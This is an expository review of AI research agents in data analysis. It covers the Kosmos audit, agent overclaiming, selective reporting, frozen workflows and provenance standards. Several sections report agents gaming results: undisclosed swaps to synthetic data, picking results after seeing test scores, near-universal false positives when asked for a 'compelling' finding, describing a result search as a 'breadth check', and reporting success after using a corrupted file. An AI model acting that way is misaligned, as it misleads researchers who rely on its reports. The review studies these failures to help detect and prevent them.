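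Some wrong numbers come from a real calculation. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates results that an agent never computed from results that it computed with a different random seed, data split or model. In the RNA-seq study, an agent might report 650 genes from an early run whose model had no term for sex, while the methods section describes a model that includes the term. A program that only searches the logs for "650" would find the number and approve the claim. The checker in *Beyond fabrication* therefore also tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source.

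*Beyond the Text* (2026) lists further mismatches between papers and their code. A script may contain results that the agent typed in directly, or a paper may name a real dataset while the code generates an artificial one.

### The Kosmos audit

The most detailed audit of an agent's written claims about biological data covers Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain that the system takes a dataset and a broad goal and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, its agents write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or the notebook with the relevant analysis.

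The team extracted 102 statements from three reports that it considered representative, and classified each as data analysis, literature or interpretation. Outside scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They checked data analysis statements by repeating the analysis, and the exact numbers did not have to match. They checked literature statements by searching for published evidence. They judged interpretations only on whether they were reasonable inferences from the report, assuming that the results behind them were correct.

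The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Judged | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about a third to 80%. The figure also excludes errors in the underlying results, which the scientists took as given. If errors in results and errors in inference are independent, an interpretation that relies on one data analysis has both a correct result and a sound inference about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.50).

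Two refuted statements came from a study of mice whose brains may be protected by cooling. Kosmos reported a strong negative correlation between one type of membrane fat and a small molecule called carnosine. The scientist who repeated the analysis found a weak correlation that was not significant. Kosmos's text matched its computed output, but that output was wrong, apparently because the agent had mixed up values for some of the mice.

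In the other statement, Kosmos interpreted a difference in membrane fats as a way of adapting to cold. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of these fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in similar mice kept warm. The scientist doubted that so small a shift mattered and pointed out that the control mice fell between the two groups, at 30.6%.

Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong, and think that it confuses statistical significance with scientific value. Each discovery in a report contains about 25 claims. At Kosmos's overall accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and the reader would not know which.

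### Overclaiming by later systems

Interpretation is still a weak point for newer models. Tests of these models use different designs, so their scores do not show whether accuracy has improved since Kosmos. In *NIBench* (2026), agents judged whether brain-imaging evidence supported a claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were each right 73.1% of the time when they had the data. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 59.3% of the time without the data, and GPT-6 Astra 40.7%, so part of the score probably reflects background knowledge or guessing.

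Opus 5.5 made 18 judgements that were too certain and 11 that were too cautious, so a general instruction to be more careful could reduce the first kind of error but increase the second. On one of the three research questions, access to the data corrected the model's usual answer for one claim but made it wrong for three. The two errors that *NIBench* examines in detail arose after the agents had obtained reproducible numbers.

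*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which a correct statistic led to an unsupported conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5 counted how many documents in a collection discussed three topics together. It found 29, where about 51 would be expected if the topics were independent, and concluded that researchers had studied the topics in isolation. But narrow topics in a mixed collection nearly always appear together less often than independence predicts, because each has its own literature. The benchmark still scored the conclusion 0.9 out of 1. Including undetected genes in the background for pathway enrichment is a similar mistake, because it also compares the result with an unrealistic baseline.

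Wrong reports often look finished. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated versions of real laboratories, compared the results of 126 runs with the hidden truth. Of these runs, 43 produced correct reports, 69 produced plausible but wrong ones, 6 produced incomplete ones and 8 produced none. Only 14 of the 83 failures would have been obvious from a missing or incomplete report. The sample was chosen to include many failed runs, so it does not give a failure rate.

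More constrained systems may overclaim less. *CogEEGAgent* (2026) describes an agent that analyses electrical recordings of the brain. In 3,100 runs, an automatic check flagged four conclusions as overclaims, but the developers found that none was an unsupported claim. They reviewed only the flagged conclusions, so the check may have missed real overclaims.

### Why unreported attempts matter

Suppose an agent tests 20 hypotheses at the 5% level, all the effects are truly zero, and the tests are independent. The chance of at least one false positive is

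$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If the agent reports only the significant result, the reader sees a p-value below 0.05 and cannot know that such a result was more likely than not. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so that each must reach 0.0025, lowers the chance to about 5%. The reader can make this correction only if the report states the number of tests.

In the RNA-seq study, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for testing 20,000 genes in one analysis, but not for running 19 other analyses with different filters or statistical models. Because those analyses would use the same ten samples, their results would be correlated, and the chance of a false finding would be lower than 64% but could still be far above 5%. Agents also make it very easy to run extra analyses. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents could produce publishable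 claims faster than other scientists can verify them.

Even an accurate count of the tests an agent ran may be too low for correcting its p-values. Suppose the agent tests up to 20 true null hypotheses, stops at the first p-value below 0.05, and multiplies that value by the number of tests so far. The chance of a false positive is then about 15%, three times the intended 5%, because the correction ignores the tests the agent would have run if it had not yet found a p-value below 0.05.

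Rerunning the chosen analysis on the same data doesn't expose this kind of selection. In a study of proteins in Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos reported that a protein score began to fall 3.47 times faster at a particular point. The Kosmos team gave the dataset and this claim to an agent five times, and all five runs supported it. This shows that the calculation is reproducible, but Kosmos had found the point in the same data, so the runs were likely to agree even if the pattern was due to chance. The team also looked for support in a separate public dataset, which is a more informative test.

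### Hidden pitfalls in AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four problems in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate machine learning research from the idea to the paper. The task was an invented puzzle in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, so the models could not have seen it in training.

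**Choice of benchmark.** The systems had to choose four of 20 datasets for testing their methods. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of runs, whatever order the list was in. Easy datasets made up 18% of The AI Scientist v2's choices when the prompt gave no earlier scores, and 47% when it listed the best previous score on each dataset.

**Data leakage** occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a score well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would be suspicious. Neither system trained on the test data. However, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs, after replacing the dataset with an artificial one or using only part of it. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, and neither paper disclosed them.

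**Choice of metric.** The systems could report one or both of two equally valid scores. Neither system seemed to choose the score that made its results look better, but the order in which the scores were listed affected which ones were reported. When one score was listed first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs. When the other was listed first, it usually reported both.

A test score stops being a fair estimate once a system uses it to choose what to report. In one study, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory each chose the best of five experiments. When the researchers reversed the ranking of the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged, the share of trials in which The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores rose from 0% to 49%. For Agent Laboratory, it rose from 1% to 10%. In bioinformatics, a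 test score would be unfair in the same way if an agent built 20 tumour classifiers and reported only the one that did best on the test patients.

These systems used 2025 models, and two systems are too few to represent the field. The faults involving selection come partly from the systems' design, because both gave the component that chooses experiments access to the test results, and a better language model would not necessarily fix that.

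### Asking for a compelling finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested whether current agents search for significant results. They simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, nine outcomes measured at two times, and no real effects. They asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and encouraged it to explore. The agent could choose the outcome, the participants to include and the other variables in the model.

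They also used data from three published experiments. In two, they shuffled who had received the treatment, and in the third they added an imaginary treatment, so there was again no effect to find. In each of these tests, an analysis chosen in advance should give a significant result about 5% of the time.

| Data with no real effect | Agent | Runs reporting p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
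| Simulated trial | GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% |
| Simulated trial | GPT-6 Luna | 98% |
| Three real experiments | GPT-6 Luna | 97% |

If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each once would give at least one false positive about 60% of the time. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so Luna probably tried many subgroups or models as well. Its individual analyses were sound, and the false findings came from choosing among them after seeing the results. In a related simulation, the researchers ran the agents' finished programs on new data containing no real effect, and each program gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time.

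An agent's own account of its search can be misleading. In another test, Luna was asked to analyse the international survey data on immigration and welfare and to lead with the most compelling finding. It ran the same regression on six outcomes and described this in its log as a "breadth check". It then chose one outcome because that outcome had "the clearest negative estimate". Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but they decided which tests to count after seeing the data, so the correction was unreliable.

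The latest models resist some kinds of pressure. Miao and colleagues found that agents assigned opposing views on immigration reported different effects. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated that experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got a similar result, with 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reporting significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reporting significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant effect that matched its assigned view. However, Luna also found a significant result in nearly every empty dataset, so resistance to a persona is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a request for a strong finding.

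A prompt can also change the conclusion without changing the estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on the same immigration question 20 times under each set of instructions. With neutral instructions, 10% of runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told the agent to select supporting results, the share rose to 90%. The estimates hardly changed, so a reviewer who checked only the coefficients would have found nothing wrong. The agent mostly left out the rule that linked the estimates to a verdict. The same prompt barely affected Codex with GPT-5.5.

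### Pre-specified plans

The most direct remedy is to commit to an analysis before seeing any results. In a version of the simulated trial where the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a pre-specified test detected the effect in 79% of datasets. Pre-specification keeps the false-positive rate at 5% and loses little power, provided the researcher chooses a good test.

However, agents do not always follow their plans. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code's written plans implied about 20 models per run, but it fitted 53 on average and exceeded its plan in every run. Human teams also ran 1.8 times as many models as they had planned. In the eye study, agents included a variable that the plan told them to leave out.

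A plan can also be too rigid. The GeneBench problems show that a good analyst has to react to faults in the data that nobody can fully list in advance. In the RNA-seq study, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent examine the sample sheet and quality reports first, then set the statistical model before it tests any genes. *CONFIRM* (2026) describes brain-imaging software that follows a similar order. The software freezes the plan before the agent reads the outcome data, then applies fixed rules to decide which claims may be reported. The evaluation measures how many well-supported claims and how many unsupported claims the rules accept. Both figures are necessary because a system could avoid reporting false claims simply by rejecting every claim.

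### Complete logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether logs help a reviewer detect the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, and asked a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to find the faulty ones. The model was right 51.4% of the time with only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selection after seeing results, the share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a 2026 version of the study with a larger improvement, from 53.7% to 81.5%.

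Even with the logs and code, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 10 of 100 projects contained a pitfall, it would flag about eight of those but also 27 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. The test may also have been easier than real auditing, because the team planted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match.

A log lists the attempts that happened, but not those the agent would have made if the results had been different. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate the effect of this choice by replaying the agent on random subsets of the data. Let $p$ be the reported p-value. The team runs the agent's chosen analysis on each subset and sorts the subsets by whether the result is at least as significant as $p$. It then replays the agent on subsets of both kinds. If the agent chooses the same analysis again in a share $a_1$ of the favourable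 subsets and $a_0$ of the others, the corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0}$$

In the immigration analysis, $p$ was 0.0123. Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 others, which gives a corrected $p$-value of about 0.03. The result was still significant, but the evidence for it was weaker than the original $p$-value indicated.

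This method reduced false positives in the simulated trial from 98% to 5.1%, but it needed 640 replays for each analysis. It also missed real effects more often than the pre-specified test. With the 6.2-point rise in employment and 240 replays, it detected an effect in 49.5% of datasets, compared with 79% for the pre-specified test. The method also needs a large sample. The simulations used subsets containing a tenth of the participants, which would be one person in the RNA-seq study.

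### Claims linked to code

Linking each claim to the code that produced it makes misstated numbers easier to find. *ScientistOne* (2026) proposes measuring the share of numerical claims in a paper that match an entry in the experiment log. A high share would rule out most invented numbers, but it would not show that the analysis was right or that the agent had reported all its attempts.

Linking statements to their sources does even less to prevent overclaiming. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that found no substantive mismatch between a generated report and its code, settings and results, but cautions that this does not replace a separate audit of the claims. Kosmos linked every statement to a notebook or a paper, yet scientists rejected 8 of its 19 interpretations. A reader can use such a link to quickly confirm that polyunsaturated fats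 made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in warm ones. Someone who knows the biology still has to decide whether that difference reflects an adaptation to cold.

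## Fixed tools, frozen workflows and records of each run

A laboratory can limit how much of an analysis the agent decides. The least restrictive arrangement lets the agent write any code. In the most restrictive, the agent helps write a workflow once, and a workflow engine then runs it without a model. The table compares these two arrangements with two intermediate ones.

| What the agent does | What can still vary between runs | What this prevents | What flexibility is lost |
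|---|---|---|---|
| Writes any code | Methods, programs, settings, order of steps | Almost nothing | None |
| Calls tools from a fixed catalogue | Choice of tools, their order and their settings | Home-made versions of standard methods | Methods outside the catalogue |
| Fills in the settings of an expert's workflow | The settings | Missing, extra or reordered steps | Studies that the workflow does not fit |
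| Designs a workflow once, which an engine then runs | Only random steps and threads in the tools | New decisions on each run | Adjusting to surprises in new data |

### Galaxy tools and custom code

Agents limited to a fixed catalogue of tools might get more answers wrong than agents that write their own code. Qiu, Lyra and Goecks compared the two approaches in *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy* (September 2026). Galaxy offers thousands of ready-made tools through a web interface and keeps a history of each analysis. Four models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna) attempted each of 160 tasks in the same harness, three times with Galaxy and three times with their own code, for a total of 3,840 completed attempts.

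| Benchmark | Tasks | Accuracy with Galaxy | Accuracy with custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkflowBench | 10 | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| CompBioBench | 100 | 87.0% | 86.7% |

The averages, weighted by the number of tasks, are 87.9% with Galaxy and 87.4% without. The largest gap, 3.6 percentage points on WorkflowBench, is the least informative because that benchmark has only ten tasks, and the gap amounts to about four attempts out of the 120 made each way, with and without Galaxy. The team, which works on Galaxy, also built WorkflowBench from Galaxy's workflow library, so Galaxy probably had a suitable tool for every task.

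In 30% to 40% of tasks, the agents went beyond the catalogue and wrote their own tools, using a Galaxy feature that runs a user's code as if it were a built-in tool. The comparison therefore shows that working through Galaxy did not reduce accuracy, but not how well agents would do with the catalogue alone. Qiu and colleagues report averages but not the spread between repeats, so the comparison also can't show whether Galaxy makes results more stable. They do say that agents frequently used different tools for the same analysis and got the same result.

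Some failures had little to do with whether agents used Galaxy or code. Most agents struggled to find the odd file out among ten sequence files, partly because they didn't think of a useful analysis to run, a problem that a catalogue of tools can't fix.

### Workflows built from ready-made steps

In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) measured how much repeated runs differed. They used Snakemake's public collection of wrappers, each of which packages one step of an analysis. An agent based on Google's Gemini received DNA reads from three samples and had to find the variants, the places where the samples differ from the reference genome. It chose the wrappers, wrote the workflow file and ran the steps one at a time. The researchers compared the results with those of a workflow written by a person.

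Of 21 runs, 19 produced a usable list of variants, and 18 of those lists matched the expert's exactly. The workflows behind them varied more, with between 3 and 11 steps and seven different sequences of operations, and in four runs the agent added its own shell commands. Sochat and Milroy compared the variants because comparing the code or the file names would have suggested far more disagreement than there was.

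The one run that differed had added an unrequested quality filter at the end. The filter removed 230 variants, about a third of the expert's list. Before that step, the run's results matched the expert's perfectly. It is debatable whether the filter was a mistake, since many analysts filter their variants and the expert's workflow is only one reasonable version. But a fixed catalogue doesn't stop an agent from adding a legitimate tool at a point where it changes the results. The task also came from a tutorial, so less familiar analyses may well vary more.

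### Settings in an expert's workflow

An agent that only fills in settings can't add a filter to the workflow. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a request, such as a comparison of Europeans and Africans in one region of the genome, into a short form with fields for populations, chromosomes and regions. Ordinary code then builds the workflow from the form. Identical forms always give identical workflows, so the model's randomness can affect only what goes into the form.

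The form can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got every field right on 44.0% of 150 test requests. Giving it reference notes of the kind that domain experts write raised this to 83.3%. The lookup tables of population codes and gene coordinates in those notes were enough to raise it to 80.0% on their own. In the remaining sixth of cases, the workflow could run without error on the wrong people or the wrong stretch of DNA. The system shows its plan to the researcher for approval first, which should catch some of these errors.

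*Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis* (Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a harder job. In an optical pooled screen, researchers typically disable different genes in a large pool of cells, photograph the cells, and read a barcode inside each one to learn which gene was disabled. Turning terabytes of images into results takes days and a lot of tuning. The paper's harness, Brieflow-auto, lets Claude Code tune an established Snakemake pipeline within ranges that the developers set. The agent may not change the pipeline's code or its quality thresholds during a run.

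The team first found that written instructions were not enough. Runs failed mainly because the agent lost track of where it was, so the harness now uses scripts to check whether a module is complete or a job may resume. The harness needs little input from the researcher. In two of the runs, it settled 212 settings and had to ask about only six and nine of them.

On five screens that people had already analysed by hand, the agent's runs gave 3.8% to 39.2% more cells with a confident match to a single gene. This measures yield, which a looser threshold can raise by letting in wrong matches. The share of barcode reads that matched the library also rose wherever both analyses had recorded it, which is some evidence that a looser threshold didn't cause the increase, but the team did not measure accuracy.

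The restrictions were a drawback in a sixth screen, which tested a drug and used a microscope whose files the pipeline couldn't read and a sequencing chemistry in which one of the four DNA letters carries no dye. The agent could diagnose each failure but could not patch the pipeline during the run. Instead, it proposed changes, which the pipeline's maintainers reviewed and sometimes adapted before accepting. This is slower than letting the agent edit the code, but every later user gets the same fix, and no result depends on a patch that other users don't have.

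### RADAgent's sixteen steps

RADAgent splits the analysis of RADseq data into 16 modules and tightly constrains each one. RADseq reads only the DNA next to sites where a chosen enzyme cuts, which makes it cheap to compare hundreds of animals or plants. Modules 0 to 7 trim the reads, sort them by individual, align them and produce a table of variants. Modules 8 to 15 narrow the table to a small panel of useful markers. An expert chose the scripts and settings in advance, including a filter that drops any variant whose rarer form makes up less than 10% of copies.

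Each step has its own agent, which receives only the instructions and tools for that step and can make at most 200 tool calls. The agent first confirms that the input files and programs exist, and counts the inputs to work out how many output files to expect. It then runs the script and compares the output with fixed criteria, such as at least 95% of reads aligned. Finally, a program outside the model inspects the files on disk, regardless of what the agent reported. The next step starts only if this one has succeeded.

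If a step fails, its agent tries a repair and reruns the script. If that doesn't work, the system restarts the whole step from a clean state and then calls a separate repair agent. The repair agent may apply only one fix at a time and may not alter the raw reads or the reference genome.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on 476 crayfish from 19 populations, using an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters on a single graphics card. Over 16 runs, the outside check overrode the agent's report in 15 of 169 step executions. In all 15, the agent had reported failure or used up its tool calls even though the output was valid, so the check saved time rather than keeping bad data out.

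The check was much weaker at detecting damage, catching only 39 of the 87 faults the team planted. It reliably detected missing and empty files but missed some truncated ones. In a separate test on variant files, it raised 9 correct alarms and 12 false ones. To find wrong numbers, the team compared files with stored correct outputs for each step, which caught all 12 files that were well formed but numerically wrong. This comparison works only for data whose correct output is already available.

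The repair process can also cause errors. When the team switched off the outside check and gave the agent a corrupted variant file, the agent substituted the wrong file and reported success.

### Bioinfoysis and PoSyMed

In RADAgent, an expert makes the main decisions before the run. Bioinfoysis leaves many of them to the agent during the run, while PoSyMed leaves them to the researcher.

The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (DeepAutonomy, 2026) describes a system in which a planning agent drafts a checklist and other agents search the literature, write code and report. After each result, the planner can revise steps that have not started, but not completed ones. Agents can't reuse results from a discarded plan as if they were current. The system also confirms that every script, table or figure an agent mentions exists.

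Bioinfoysis scored 82.4% on the 205 questions of BixBench with Kimi-K2.6 and 79.0% with GPT-5.4. When the team fixed the plan before execution, GPT-5.4's score fell to 72.2%, or 14 fewer correct answers. Each setup has only one score, so some of the drop may be due to chance. A real drop is plausible, though, because a plan written before anyone opens the files can easily rest on a wrong guess about what a column means.

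The report also compares Bioinfoysis with language models that answer directly. With Bioinfoysis, average accuracy across four models rose from 41.7% to 69.7% on questions about DNA and protein sequences, and from 3.1% to 27.6% on questions that require a database lookup. These gains show the value of tools and code more than the value of flexible planning.

*Biomedical systems biology workflow orchestration and execution with PoSyMed* (Süwer, Chervontseva and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that restricts the model to suggestions. The model proposes tools and settings from a store and prompts the researcher for any missing required settings, but the researcher decides what runs. Each tool has declared inputs and outputs, and the platform rejects workflows that connect incompatible steps. Nobody can change a tool version or its container after the platform publishes them.

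Süwer and colleagues got all 20 of their test tools and all ten test workflows to run. They also asked the assistant 120 questions with each of four small open-weight models. A language model graded the answers, with manual corrections. The scores were consistently high, although the assistant often skipped steps the team had expected. They acknowledge that they did not compare PoSyMed with other systems, so their evaluation shows that the design works, but not that it gives correct results more often than Galaxy or an unrestricted agent.

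### Keeping the workflow instead of rerunning the model

A laboratory can let an agent work freely and still end up with a frozen workflow, a pipeline that runs without further decisions by a model. Once the agent has chosen an analysis of the ten RNA-seq samples, it can turn its scripts into a Snakemake or Nextflow workflow with fixed settings and software versions. *R-LAM* (2026) mentions Snakemaker, which converts loose scripts into maintainable Snakemake workflows.

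The model then no longer matters for recomputing the result. Let $D$ be the data, $q$ the request, $M$ the model and $\varepsilon$ all the random variation in its output. The agent produces a workflow $W$, and running $W$ in a software environment $E$ produces the result $R$:

$$W = g(D, q, M, \varepsilon), \qquad R = W(D, E)$$

The model appears only in the first equation, so anyone who has the workflow, data and environment can recompute $R$, even if the provider has retired the model and nobody could get it to write the same code again.

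This works only if $W$ includes everything the agent did. If the agent removed a failed sample by hand between two scripts, the workflow has to contain that removal. If it downloaded an annotation, the laboratory has to keep the file. A language model may also be part of the analysis, for example to label groups of cells, which puts $M$ back into the second equation. The simplest solution is to save the labels as a data file and have the workflow read them. Running the workflow from the raw data in an empty folder, without the agent, will usually reveal anything missing.

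Bioinfoysis lost accuracy with a fixed plan, but that plan was fixed before the agent had examined the data. A laboratory can freeze a workflow after the agent has explored the data and a person has reviewed the choices, so the lost accuracy is not a direct argument against freezing. Losing flexibility matters more when the laboratory reuses the workflow. If the next ten samples come from a kit with a different strandedness, the engine will apply the old setting without reporting an error. A workflow meant for reuse should therefore test such assumptions and stop if they fail.

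### What a complete record contains

A frozen workflow does not show why the agent chose one annotation over another, or how many other analyses it tried. That information has to come from a record of the run.

| Item | In the RNA-seq study | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data checksums | One for each FASTQ file and the sample sheet | Nobody can tell whether a file has changed |
| Reference versions | Genome, annotation and pathway database releases, with checksums | Gene names and positions may not match |
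| Container digests | A checksum of the container that holds Salmon | A label such as "latest" may now point to other software |
| Commands | The full Salmon command and the DESeq2 formula | The written methods may differ from what ran |
| Seeds | The seed for gene set enrichment | P-values shift slightly on each run |
| Model version | The exact model identifier, its settings and the harness release | Nobody knows which agent made the choices |
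| Prompts | The request and any standing instructions | A request for a "compelling" finding stays hidden |
| Trace | Every command and output, including abandoned analyses | Readers can't count the attempts |
| Human interventions | A note that a researcher excluded a sample, and why | A person's decision looks like the agent's |

Somebody needs the data, references, containers, commands and seeds to recompute the result. The other items explain how the agent and the researcher arrived at it, but even a perfect trace can't replace a lost reference genome. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) similarly distinguishes inspecting a record, which people can do if they can follow the links between its parts, from reusing the computation, which they can do only if the inputs and the conditions of the run have survived.

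*Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) proposes a minimum record that overlaps with the lower half of the table. It includes the model's version and configuration, the prompts and interaction logs, the outputs, and traces of human editing that separate the AI's text from the final version. Bioinfoysis saves much of the upper half as well, including checksums of its output files. It also lists the fields it failed to capture, which is useful because a blank entry for human interventions could otherwise mean that nobody intervened or that nobody kept track.

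### Workflow Run RO-Crate and PROV-AGENT

If every laboratory invents its own format for these records, other people's software can't read them. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) suggests building on existing provenance standards and adding details about models and decisions. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2023) describe one such standard, Workflow Run RO-Crate, in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*. An RO-Crate is a folder of research files with one plain-text metadata file, readable by both people and programs, that describes the files and how they relate.

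The standard separates the plan of a workflow from the record of a run. The plan lists the steps and the inputs they need, while the record gives the actual files, settings, times and outcome. The standard defines three levels of detail for the record. Process Run Crate describes individual programs that ran one after another, with or without a workflow. Workflow Run Crate describes a workflow run as a single event, and Provenance Run Crate adds every step inside it.

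Leo and colleagues illustrate the simplest level with a person who runs one command to take the first ten lines of a file and another to sort them. The record links the two commands because the output of the first is the input of the second, even though no workflow existed. A coding agent that issues commands one at a time works in much the same way, and software could record its work like this too.

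By the time of the paper, six workflow systems could produce these records. Galaxy users, for instance, can export one from the web interface after a run. The program runcrate can use a record to repeat the computation if the workflow is in the Common Workflow Language format. Leo and colleagues caution that a full rerun won't always be possible, but say that containers make it much easier.

W3C PROV is a general web standard for describing data, activities and whoever is responsible for them. It predates most of today's agents, and its basic vocabulary has no term for a prompt. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard with terms for the AI agent, each tool it runs, each call to a model, and the prompt and response of that call. It links all of these to the ordinary steps and files of the workflow, whereas many agent frameworks store prompts in a separate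 log.

The simplified record below combines the two approaches for one step of the RNA-seq study.

```json
{
  "@graph": [
    {
      "@id": "#quantify-patient-3",
      "@type": "CreateAction",
      "instrument": {"@id": "#salmon"},
      "object": [
        {"@id": "patient3_R1.fastq.gz"},
        {"@id": "patient3_R2.fastq.gz"},
        {"@id": "#strand-setting"}
      ],
      "result": {"@id": "patient3/quant.sf"},
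      "wasInformedBy": {"@id": "#model-call-41"}
    },
    {
      "@id": "#strand-setting",
      "@type": "PropertyValue",
      "name": "libType",
      "value": "ISR"
    },
    {
      "@id": "#model-call-41",
      "@type": "AIModelInvocation",
      "model": "GPT-5.6 Sol",
      "prompt": "prompts/41.txt",
      "response": "responses/41.txt"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first block describes one run of Salmon. "Instrument" is the program, "object" lists its inputs and "result" is the file it wrote. The second block gives the strand setting in Salmon's notation. The third identifies the language model call that led to this command and gives the location of its prompt and response. A full record would add the checksums, the container, the reference files and the times.

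If patient 3's counts look strange, a researcher can start from quant.sf, find the strand setting, and open the response in which the model chose it. The response may show whether the agent tested a sample of reads or assumed a common kit. The researcher can also follow the links forward to every later table that used the file. Souza and colleagues list five such queries, including where an error began and how it spread.

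PROV-AGENT reports a preliminary evaluation on a metal 3D-printing workflow in which GPT-4o chose settings layer by layer. Part of that workflow was still under development. The first version of PROV-AGENT captured the model's name and settings, but stored only an identifier and a name for the agent. None of these tests has yet shown that such a record helps people find errors in a genomic analysis faster than reading the trace.

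### Wrong choices in a frozen workflow

Pham and Hy credit workflow engines with improving "procedural reproducibility", but repeating a procedure exactly also repeats its errors. If a laboratory froze one of the scripts from the eye study that wrongly left out 184 eyes, every rerun would leave out the same eyes and give the same numbers. Likewise, a workflow that used all annotated genes as the background would have reported the same 601 false pathways on every run with the dataset that Bora and colleagues examined.

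A choice that suits one study can also be wrong for another. RADAgent's filter against rare variants makes sense for a panel of markers that should be informative in many populations. The same filter would remove evidence researchers need in a study of recent population history, where rare variants carry much of the information. The workflow would still finish, and all its file checks could pass.

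Freezing a workflow makes a wrong choice easier to correct once somebody has found it. A laboratory that has used the workflow on 50 datasets can change the faulty line of code and rerun all 50. If an agent had written new code for each dataset, someone would have to search 50 scripts, some of which might contain the error in another form or not at all.

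## Testing an agent's analysis before relying on it

A laboratory that relies on a frozen workflow can test the code once, and the test results hold until somebody changes the code, the software versions or the type of data. An agent that chooses its steps anew for each dataset has no fixed code to test. One correct result shows only that one run went well, so the laboratory needs many runs to learn how often the agent goes wrong. Most of the tests below suit both arrangements, but a workflow can pass a test that the agent that wrote it would fail.

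### Checks on files and counts

The easiest tests compare totals between steps. Suppose patient 3's FASTQ files hold 30 million read pairs and Trim Galore's report lists 400,000 as dropped. STAR's reported input should then be 29.6 million pairs. Each column of the count table should also add up to the total in that sample's quant.sf file. A shortfall in a column may mean that the annotation has no gene for some of the transcripts, which suggests mismatched versions.

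These checks catch lost samples, truncated files and steps that read the wrong file. They miss any error that leaves the totals intact, such as swapped labels. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured a similar limit with 74 faulty reports of scientific calculations. A program that traced every number to its source flagged all 49 cases where the report, results file and run log disagreed, and none of the 25 where all three contained the same wrong value.

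### Truth sets

A truth set is data with a known correct answer. The best-known ones in genomics come from Genome in a Bottle (GIAB), a project of the US standards institute NIST. GIAB combined data from several sequencing technologies to list the variants in a few people's genomes, and marked the regions where it considers the list reliable. A laboratory can run its pipeline on reads from one of these people and compare the results with GIAB's list.

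Suppose the truth set lists ten variants in a short stretch of DNA. The pipeline reports nine, and eight of them match. There are then eight true positives (TP), one false positive (FP) and two false negatives (FN). The usual scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.80$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{16}{19} \approx 0.84$$

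Precision is the share of reported variants that are real, and recall is the share of real variants that the pipeline found. F1 combines the two, so it may not show which one is poor. In the Snakemake experiment with 21 runs, one agent added a filter that removed about a third of the expert's variants. If the expert's list were correct and complete, that run would have perfect precision, a recall of about 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80.

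Matching positions is not enough to compare variants. Deleting any one "CA" from CACACA leaves CACA, so two programs can record the same deletion at different positions. If one of the eight matches above were such a deletion, a comparison by position alone would count it as both a false positive and a false negative, and F1 would fall to 0.74. *Minimizing reference bias with an imputed personalized reference* used hap.py, a standard program that compares the resulting sequences and can also score each variant type and region separately.

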